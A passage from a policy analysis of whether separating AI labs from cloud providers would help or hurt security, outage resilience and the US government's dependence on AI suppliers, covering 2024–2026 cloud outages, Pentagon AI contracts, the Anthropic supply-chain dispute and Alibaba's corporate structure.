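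The US Air Force faced a practical version of the choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. It had 18 specialists discuss the risks at a workshop. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the results, which Fred Schneider wrote up with Ken Birman, a fellow computer scientist at Cornell. They divided attacks into three kinds:

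- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. A standard set-up prepared by experts is a good defence.
- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. Identical machines make these worse.
- **Trust attacks** exploit one machine's willingness to believe another. A network of different systems can be more exposed, because one compromised machine may open the way to the rest.

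The specialists believed configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm it. Birman and Schneider recommended using the standard software while automatically varying details such as where each machine stores things in memory. An attack designed for one arrangement usually crashes the program on another before it can steal anything. This defence turns some thefts into outages, which helps a lab guarding its weights but may hurt a commander who needs the system during a battle.

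*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called this combination of uniform software and automatic variation "a very sensible defense". A large cloud company could use this defense without being broken up. It could also have separate teams write two versions of its most important programs, though it would need a reason to pay for the second.

### When one company's security depends on another's

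Separate companies may also spend too little on security because each is exposed to the others' mistakes. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in itself, but not from those in bags transferred from the other airline.

In an example with two airlines, screening luggage costs an airline 185 and an explosion costs it 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of an explosion from its own luggage and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline.

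| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of screening | 185 | 285 |
| Expected cost of not screening | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If both screen, each pays 185 and neither has a reason to stop. If neither screens, each can expect to lose 280, but an airline that started screening on its own would be slightly worse off. Both could therefore remain unprotected even though both would be better off if they both screened.

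The problem is worse in computer networks, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities, a company would pay up to 200 for security if all its partners were secure. It would pay at most 180 with one careless partner, 162 with two and 77 with nine, and the amount approaches zero as the number of careless partners grows.

A lab that rents from several clouds has much the same problem if the clouds' staff can reach its weights. A thief can go through a careless supplier, however well the lab guards its own offices. The supplier's incentive to prevent theft may be even weaker than in the model, since it might lose a customer and some reputation while the lab would lose its main asset. An integrated firm bears the whole loss and can order each department to protect the others. This is the best theoretical reason to think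 common ownership could improve security.

It is not a guarantee. Kunreuther and Heal note that the departments of a decentralised firm can have the same problem, as at Barings, a bank destroyed by one trader in its Singapore branch. They also describe ways to correct the incentives of separate companies. In the airline example, a fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would make screening the better choice whatever the other airline did. If each airline had to pay for the damage it caused to the other, it would be willing to spend up to 300 on screening. An industry association could also require its members to refuse bags from airlines that did not screen.

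Labs could use similar methods. A contract could make a cloud company pay for a theft that its negligence caused, and a lab could refuse to send weights to any data centre that had not passed an inspection. Such demands are easier to make when the lab can choose between clouds. One large customer might raise the industry's standards, since *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which a change by some participants leads the others to follow.

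The model does not include losses that a contract cannot remedy. If a foreign army got a dangerous AI model, no cloud company could pay full compensation, and money would not undo the harm. For losses that large, an inspection before the weights arrive is worth more than a right to sue afterwards.

### Would one big project be safer than several?

Hadshar and Davidson considered a much more extreme form of concentration in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they called a rough research note. They asked what would happen if Western countries merged all their efforts to build AGI into one.

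A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would have more money for security than any one of several projects, and probably closer help from American intelligence agencies. But it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. The government could also help several projects protect themselves, or require them to.

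They also divided the attack surface into a part that grows with the number of projects, such as separate security systems, and a part that grows with total size, such as employees and buildings. Combining three projects of 1,000 people each removes some duplicate systems but still leaves about 3,000 people whom a spy could recruit. If the merged project then grew to 5,000 people, it might have a larger attack surface than the three did.

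Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would want them more, and they could not tell which effect was larger. They thought merging projects was more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive. Overall they leaned slightly against a single project, mainly because it would give too much power to whoever controlled it.

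The comparison fits a horizontal split best, because each project in it develops its own models. If several labs have models of similar ability, a thief can target the least protected lab, and excellent security at the others does little to keep that ability secret. A vertical split creates no additional frontier models, so the amount worth stealing stays about the same, though the split changes who guards it.

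### Whether different owners would have prevented recent outages

Large cloud failures have become more frequent. A tracker cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) counted 18 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the network company Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years. The best-known failures since 2024 had different causes, and separate ownership would have helped in only some of them.

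In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. The update needed 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one caused a memory error, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

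Corrigan uses the CrowdStrike outage to show the danger of relying on a few companies. The outage is weak evidence about integration, because CrowdStrike was already independent of Microsoft and of the organisations it disrupted. If those organisations had used a wider range of security products, fewer would have failed at the same time. Sending the update to a small group of customers first would also have limited the damage.

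In October 2025, problems in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces them to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Three copies of a program, each in a different location, maintained the list of addresses at which other systems could find the database. One copy was running unusually late and replaced the current list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists at the time, then deleted that one and left the database with no address. None of the three copies could repair the mistake.

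Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the system that starts new servers had built up a backlog and did not recover fully until the afternoon. Servers that were already running stayed up. Keeping the copies in different places protected Amazon against a fire or power cut in one building, but not against a flaw in the program all three were running.

Separating Amazon's models from its cloud would have made no difference. A customer with a working copy at another cloud company could have switched to it, and customers with copies of their databases in other Amazon regions could still use those. If Amazon's cloud had already been split into two companies, both might have inherited the flaw, but they probably would not have failed on the same night, because the flaw took unlucky timing to trigger. An attacker who knew about it might have been able to choose the moment and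 disable both.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of Amazon's size. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the strikes disrupted banking and payments. Some services were still disrupted ten days later.

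A cloud region has several zones so that a failure in one does not stop the others, but nearby zones are exposed to the same war, as are competing companies' data centres in the same cities. Placing data centres farther apart would have helped more than dividing them among different owners, and a company as large as Amazon can offer customers a backup copy on another continent.

Separating military work from civilian work might have mattered more. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). If that was the reason, civilian customers were at risk because they shared a building with a military customer. Amazon could put military work in separate buildings without changing who owns them.

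On 20 October 2026, a power failure disabled one of Google's three London cloud zones for about eight hours. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash, and courts in England and Wales lost the video system they use for remote hearings. A bank with a working copy of its systems in another Google zone might have kept running without a second cloud company. But zones can fail together. In May, lightning disturbed the power supply to Microsoft's cooling systems in the western United States, and the heat forced shutdowns in two zones for 22 hours.

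Having two suppliers is not always enough, because both may rely on the same infrastructure. In ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, Scott Dawson, who runs a payments company, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. After a horizontal breakup, banks and their regulators would still have to trace who supplies the suppliers and test whether the backup works when the main cloud is off.

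On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams, the Copilot AI assistant and other Microsoft services began to fail in 74 countries. Reports differ on whether the outage lasted more than 12 hours or over a day. Microsoft said that an earlier upgrade to its network had introduced a problem, which a later change exposed. When engineers restarted servers, returning traffic overwhelmed some of them again. Police forces in Britain could not receive crime reports online, and Australia's spy agency and federal police were also affected, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). One estimate put insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

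Separate ownership might have limited the damage here, but the useful division would have been between applications. Many organisations lost email, meetings and their AI assistant together because they bought all three from Microsoft and the products relied on the same email system. An agency that bought its meeting service from another company could still have held meetings. In 2003 Geer and colleagues had proposed splitting Office into its components, though their aim was to make the connections between those components safer.

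Separating Microsoft's models from its cloud would have helped less. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported trouble with the connectors that link their models to Microsoft's services. An independent assistant could not have read a user's Outlook messages while Outlook was down, though it could have continued other work.

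## Whether integrated firms are more dependable government partners

A government can lose access to a cloud service or AI model even when the data centres are working, because the supplier refuses a job or loses officials' trust. Defenders of large technology firms consider them the safer partners. That depends on whether a supplier can deliver at the scale a military needs, has clearance for secret work and accepts the government's terms. It also depends on whether the government could replace the supplier after a refusal or failure, and large suppliers may be harder to replace. The best evidence comes from the Pentagon, because it has bought AI both from integrated firms and from labs that own no cloud.

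### How the Pentagon buys AI

Much of the military's AI runs on commercial clouds that the Pentagon has accredited and sorts by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified work, and Level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026).

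Only Amazon and Microsoft qualified for the JEDI contract, which went to Microsoft in 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), has four suppliers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Demarest 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*). Agencies can order from any of the four at all three classification levels, for use anywhere from the continental United States to a ship or a coral atoll (Lopez 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). JWCC has a $9 billion ceiling, and orders have totaled more than $3.9 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*.

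The Pentagon therefore went from two eligible clouds to four without a breakup. All four belong to very large companies, which fits Bateman's view that this work needs scale. But Oracle has no frontier model of its own, so a cloud company can qualify without being a leading AI developer.

In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. The main contract is again for very large American clouds. Two further tiers, planned for 2027, would admit smaller providers and let new providers start joining before they have full authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. The Pentagon aims to buy from more than the four largest companies, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*.

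The Pentagon has bought models separately. In June and July 2025 it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers.

| Developer | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Google | Agreed in May 2026 to supply classified networks |
| OpenAI | Made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026 and was on the May list |
| xAI | Made a deal for classified systems in February 2026. Now part of SpaceX, which was on the May list |
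| Anthropic | The Pentagon cancelled its contracts in March 2026 |

The May list had eight companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), says the companies will supply AI for "lawful operational use". Some were already under contract that day, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say what it would pay.

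### How labs without a cloud reach classified networks

Anthropic, the least integrated of the main firms, was the first frontier developer on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It got there through other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Palantir would offer Claude on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited for secret data. Claude later became part of Palantir's Maven toolkit.

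The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this works:

1. Anthropic gives the Pentagon or one of its main contractors a finished model. Since March 2025 this has been Claude Gov, a version for national security users.
2. The cloud company and the Pentagon test the model. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests.
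3. Military staff use the model through the contractor's platform. Anthropic cannot see what they ask, and it cannot change the model or shut it down.
4. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which goes through testing again.

The arrangement shows that an agency doesn't need to get its model and cloud from the same company. After a vertical split, Gemini could reach classified networks on Google's cloud in the same way. But the separated lab would still need an accredited cloud, and most companies that own one also sell competing models.

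A separated lab would also need its own permissions. Anthropic waited 18 months for a Top Secret facility clearance. If the Gemini lab became a separate company and had to wait as long, it might not be able to do some of the work it had done as part of Google, unless the government let it operate under Google's clearance in the meantime. Ramzanali's sample bill would forbid cloud companies from selling AI models, so agencies that order a model through their cloud supplier would need a separate contract with the lab.

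### What small suppliers struggle with

In 2020 Foster and Arnold found that Pentagon contracting favoured large firms because it was slow and expensive, required costly certifications, and depended on unstable budgets.

Congress and the Pentagon have created ways around this, including research grants for small businesses and flexible agreements that skip many of the usual rules, with mixed results. Five audits found that the Pentagon did not give priority to small businesses, and other investigations found that large companies received a disproportionate share of the benefits. Foster and Arnold did not think these programmes could handle a contract the size of JEDI.

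They expected the companies created by a breakup to be too large for the small-business programmes, but perhaps large enough not to need them. Anthropic's later growth supports this, because it shows that a lab can become very large without owning a cloud. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at almost $2 trillion, about the combined value of Amazon and Microsoft when they were the only eligible bidders for JEDI.

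Reflection's place on the list is evidence that officials can also lower the barriers and let a new company in quickly if they want to. The company had not yet released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon in July 2026 to ask why officials had chosen it and what criteria they had used (Warren, 2026). Its selection doesn't yet show that a small supplier can deliver.

Foster and Arnold also thought smaller firms might be safer partners because they have less business abroad. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped Kaspersky, a Russian security company, over worries about Russian intelligence. A firm with large foreign markets may also value those markets more than a few military contracts.

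### Google left military work and came back

Google was the first big AI firm to withdraw from Pentagon work. Under Project Maven, which began in 2017, it built software that recognised objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and in June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract, because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles and because it lacked some of the required certifications.

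Google returned in stages, winning a place on the JWCC contract in 2022 and removing the ban on weapons work from its principles in February 2025. In December 2025, its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which had more than 1.3 million users within five months.

Google was already highly integrated in 2018, but that did not make it willing to do defence work. It could refuse because it earned almost nothing from defence. A company like Lockheed Martin, which made 70% of its sales to the government in 2017, can hardly refuse.

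After Google left Maven, the Pentagon found other contractors, and the programme later became one of the ways the military used Claude.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the law had not kept up with what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

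Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

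Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Early in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

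Michael's most serious argument was about control during a war. He said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission during an operation. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models.

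Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached different results.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| What it means | Permanent injunction against the government | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

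In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought those intentions made no difference. The law at issue covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted that as manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

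On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Washington ruling stays in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

### What each side takes from the dispute

The Pentagon's supporters think the supplier tried to keep a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But Thayer thought the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical technology.

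Anthropic's supporters think the government punishes suppliers for setting limits. The company told the Washington court that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Its supporters include Leon Panetta, the former defence secretary who earlier signed letters defending Big Tech against antitrust bills. Panetta and others argue that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

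The record of which companies signed and which refused fits differences in leadership and staff better than differences in ownership, though there are too few companies to be sure. A defender of integrated firms can point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed in May, while the lab that refused was independent. But OpenAI, which also started as a lab without a cloud, signed too, and Google refused in 2018 while owning more of the stack than anyone.

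The ruling could affect integrated firms too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Google and OpenAI also train their models to refuse some requests. If fear of a designation discourages firms from setting limits, all of them may look equally willing, and it will be hard to tell whether a firm's structure affects its willingness.

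Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic also exposed a weakness of independent labs. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, are military contractors. If the courts had let the ban stand and officials had enforced it literally, Anthropic could have lost access to that computing. Google could not have lost its own data centres this way. Separation would therefore give the government more power over a lab, which could help hold companies accountable but could also be abused.

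### Could the Pentagon switch suppliers?

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from 5 March, or until about 1 September, to remove Claude. When it announced the May agreements, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". ChatGPT and other models were to replace Claude on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

By November the switch seemed largely complete for military operations. In a 20 November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael was asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refused to do, but he did not rule out other uses.

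The switch was not easy. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed, according to the same account. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during a war. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with advanced cyber skills. April news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. Officials apparently thought they could replace Claude for most work but could not yet replace Mythos.

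The Pentagon has published no comparison of Claude with its replacements, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lost anything by switching. In July, Warren asked for its tests of different models. She also suspected that officials were using the new agreements to pressure Anthropic into giving way, not just to avoid dependence.

A lab's refusal does less immediate harm than an outage, since Anthropic cannot shut down a model that the Pentagon already has. But the military can lose access to the next version, and an old model soon falls behind newer ones. Michael's list of suppliers included developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Pentagon can keep a copy of such a model and continue using it even if the developer stops helping.

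Clouds are expensive for any customer to leave and much harder to replace than models. The Navy expects its orders under JWCC to reduce "single point dependencies", according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026). The successor contract makes data transfer and portability one of the suppliers' seven main tasks. If the Pentagon enforces this requirement, leaving a cloud will be easier, whoever owns the models.

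In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was able to drop Claude without losing Amazon's cloud because the two belonged to different companies. A similar dispute with Google could put both Gemini and one of the military's four main clouds at risk.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

Microsoft accepted the government's terms and was one of its largest suppliers, but it took a risk that officials said they had not known about. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that, for almost a decade, Microsoft engineers in China had been helping to maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data.

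Pentagon rules kept foreign engineers from accessing these systems directly, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered instructions written by engineers in China. The escorts were often much less skilled than the engineers, and some said they could not tell whether an instruction was harmful. ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft had given the Pentagon mentioned escorted staff without saying that any were in China.

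Within days Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. In August Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern. He also ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had left anything in the code. The Pentagon tightened its rules for cloud companies, and in December 2025 Congress banned people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing the Pentagon's clouds. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers misused their access.

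Microsoft remained a major supplier after the Cyber Safety Review Board criticised its security culture. In 2026 it was on the list for classified networks, and the Pentagon announced a $9.7 billion contract with Dell for Microsoft services. The Pentagon said the contract combined existing budgets.

Microsoft used the escorts because it had a worldwide workforce and wanted to keep costs down, reasons unrelated to its models. This fits Foster and Arnold's point about foreign ties, since a smaller company with only American staff would not have needed escorts.

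The treatment of Microsoft is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Anthropic. Microsoft had let people in China help run military systems, and it received a letter and an audit. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance and no known breach of military data, yet officials tried to cut it off from every company that works with the Pentagon. Microsoft corrected the problem quickly and did not argue in public, which may explain some of the difference. The Pentagon could also do without Claude far more easily than without Windows, Office and Azure.

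### The power to stop a release

The government's power over AI firms goes beyond deciding what to buy. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said the framework was not a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

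Anthropic's compliance is evidence that firms that aren't integrated can also be easy to control. The company sells its models through several clouds, and the government still got both models withdrawn. Officials needed legal power over the developer, which did not depend on who owned the data centres.

The June withdrawal also affects how dependable any American supplier looks to its customers, including foreign governments. A customer may trust Anthropic or Google completely and still lose a model for almost three weeks because of a decision in Washington. Buying from a larger firm does not remove that risk if it has to obey the same order.

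### Would fewer partners be easier to oversee?

Officials who want to test every powerful model before release would rather deal with three developers than thirty, because they have fewer places to inspect and can get to know each company's staff and systems. This is a reasonable argument against splitting one lab into several. It is a much weaker argument against separating labs from cloud providers, because that would not change the number of frontier developers.

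An integrated firm can make some kinds of oversight simpler. If something goes wrong with Gemini on a military network, the Pentagon can ask one company for the records of both the model and the cloud. With Claude, it might have to ask Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon. But a government that relies on one company for the whole explanation has fewer ways to check that explanation. In the Claude arrangement, by contrast, the cloud company tests the model that the lab supplies.

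Having fewer partners does not guarantee that anyone outside the Pentagon can oversee them. Eight agreements are few enough for Congress to read, but in July Warren was still asking to see them. She did not know whether all the companies had accepted the same terms, or what limits the agreements set on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The obstacle was secrecy, which would block oversight just as effectively with any number of suppliers.

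The main counterargument is CNAS's worry that a company could become too big to fail. Officials can credibly threaten a supplier only if they could manage without it. The Pentagon could carry out its threat against Anthropic because other models were available, but it had much less leverage over Microsoft. Large partners may therefore deliver more reliably but be harder to discipline when they do something wrong.

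With a vertical split, officials who lost confidence in Gemini could exclude it without getting into a dispute with the company that stores their data. They can already try to exclude a single product, but while Google owns both the model and the cloud, it can bargain over them together. A split would not protect the government from a cloud company that behaved as Microsoft did. To guard against that, the Pentagon would need other clouds ready to take over the work.

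## Whether the United States needs integrated firms to match Alibaba and other Chinese rivals

Defenders of integrated firms fear that a breakup would let China get ahead in AI, which would make even a dependable American supplier less useful to the government. Their obvious example is Alibaba, which owns chips, a large cloud and leading models, much as Google does. But Alibaba's example shows that the United States needs such a firm only if integration is what makes the Chinese firms strong and American companies cannot get the same benefits by contract.

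### Alibaba's chips, cloud and models

T-Head, the chip-design unit of China's biggest e-commerce company, Alibaba, dates from 2018 and sells AI processors under the name Zhenwu. It had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60% of them served outside customers through Alibaba's cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. In September T-Head unveiled the Zhenwu V900, which Alibaba calls the most powerful AI chip in China. The Standard's *Alibaba plans to spin off chip unit T-Head for separate Hong Kong* reports that the V900 should be three times as fast as its predecessor and work in clusters of up to 500,000 chips. It goes on sale in early 2027. Alibaba's claim about the V900's rank in China does not show how it compares with chips from Nvidia or Google.

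Alibaba had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, more than any competitor, according to a market study cited in its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Revenue from cloud and chips rose 53% in the September quarter, to about 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). The company plans more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

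In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and let anyone download it. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, followed in November. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, but it did not release the weights, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Qwen is still the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world.

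Alibaba's investment is large by Chinese standards. By late 2025 it had promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and it has since said it will spend more. Tencent, its main rival among China's large internet companies, was spending about $1.8 billion a quarter at the time, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. But the largest American technology companies had committed $320 billion to AI for 2025 alone, according to the R Street Institute, six times Alibaba's three-year pledge.

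Alibaba's accounts also show which part of the company supports the models. In the June quarter, on its adjusted measure of operating profit, e-commerce earned 39.7 billion yuan and chips and cloud earned 5.6 billion. Models and AI applications lost 13.9 billion. In the September quarter the cloud unit's profit rose to 8.8 billion yuan and the model unit's loss narrowed to 10.5 billion, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026). The cloud and chip business therefore earned too little in either quarter to cover the losses on models, and shopping made up the difference. (The split is not exact, since the model unit presumably buys computing from the cloud unit at prices that Alibaba sets.)

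The vertical split in the American proposals would not necessarily end that kind of subsidy. Under a rule like Jayapal's, Google could sell off its cloud and chip businesses and keep Gemini together with its search engine. Gemini would still have a rich parent company, as Qwen does, but Google would have to rent computing power for it.

### Huawei, Baidu and the labs without a cloud

Alibaba is one of several Chinese companies that have their own chips, cloud and models. Others include Huawei, the telecommunications company, which designs Ascend chips, and Baidu, the search company, which designs Kunlun chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best-known Chinese labs without a large cloud.

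| Developer | Chips | Cloud | Models | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Own (Zhenwu), plus other firms' | Own | Qwen | Shopping, cloud, share sales |
| Huawei | Own (Ascend) | Own | Pangu | Network equipment, phones |
| Baidu | Own (Kunlun), plus other firms' | Own | Ernie | Search advertising, cloud |
| DeepSeek | Other firms' | None | DeepSeek | At first, its founder's hedge fund |
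| Moonshot | Other firms' | None | Kimi | Outside investors, including Alibaba |

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its trading research. DeepSeek therefore had access to a cluster, though it did not rent computing to anyone else. Moonshot is more like Anthropic. Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024, and Tencent invested later. Moonshot's Kimi models compete directly with Alibaba's Qwen, just as Anthropic's Claude competes with the models of Anthropic's shareholders Amazon and Google.

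Like the United States, China therefore has both integrated giants and labs that take some of the giants' money and compete with them, so there is no single Chinese structure for the United States to copy.

### Alibaba's own attempt at a breakup

In March 2023 Alibaba announced that it would split into six units, most of which could seek their own stock-market listings. Its logistics arm, Cainiao, filed for a listing that September. Alibaba intended to keep more than half of Cainiao's shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba to Spin Off Cainiao Logistics Unit for Hong Kong IPO* (2023), but it planned to spin off the cloud unit completely.

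On 16 November 2023, Alibaba called off the spin-off of its cloud unit. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the month before, and Alibaba said this had "created uncertainties for the prospects" of the unit, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *China's Alibaba scraps cloud unit spin-off citing US chip curbs*. The company feared that the unit might be unable to offer some services or carry out existing contracts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Alibaba Cancels Spinoff for Cloud Computing Division Due to Export Controls Uncertainty* (2023). Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell by almost 10% the next day, Fortune (2023) reported.

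Chip controls may not have been the only reason Alibaba cancelled the spin-off of its cloud unit. Daniel Zhang had stepped down as head of the group to run the unit, then left that job too within months. Alibaba also shelved the listing of Freshippo, a grocery chain with little need for AI chips, so low investor confidence probably played some part. But the stated reason is believable, because nobody could tell buyers of the cloud unit's shares how many chips it could get.

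Alibaba's abandoned plan to separate its cloud division would not have separated the layers of AI. The division housed Qwen, so the cloud and the models would have left together as a smaller integrated AI firm without a shopping business. Alibaba attributed the reversal to an uncertain supply of chips and did not say that the cloud worked better as part of an e-commerce company. Both points weaken the example for defenders of American integration, who could cite Alibaba as a company that tried separation and changed its mind.

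Since then Alibaba has gone back to central control. In the June quarter of 2026 it merged its Chinese and international shopping businesses with Freshippo. It combined the cloud with T-Head in one unit and put its model labs and AI applications in another. This division is close to the one Jayapal would make between AI infrastructure and AI systems, except that Alibaba owns both sides. Alibaba evidently thinks a cloud and a model lab can have separate managers and accounts, but it has not tested whether they could operate without a common owner.

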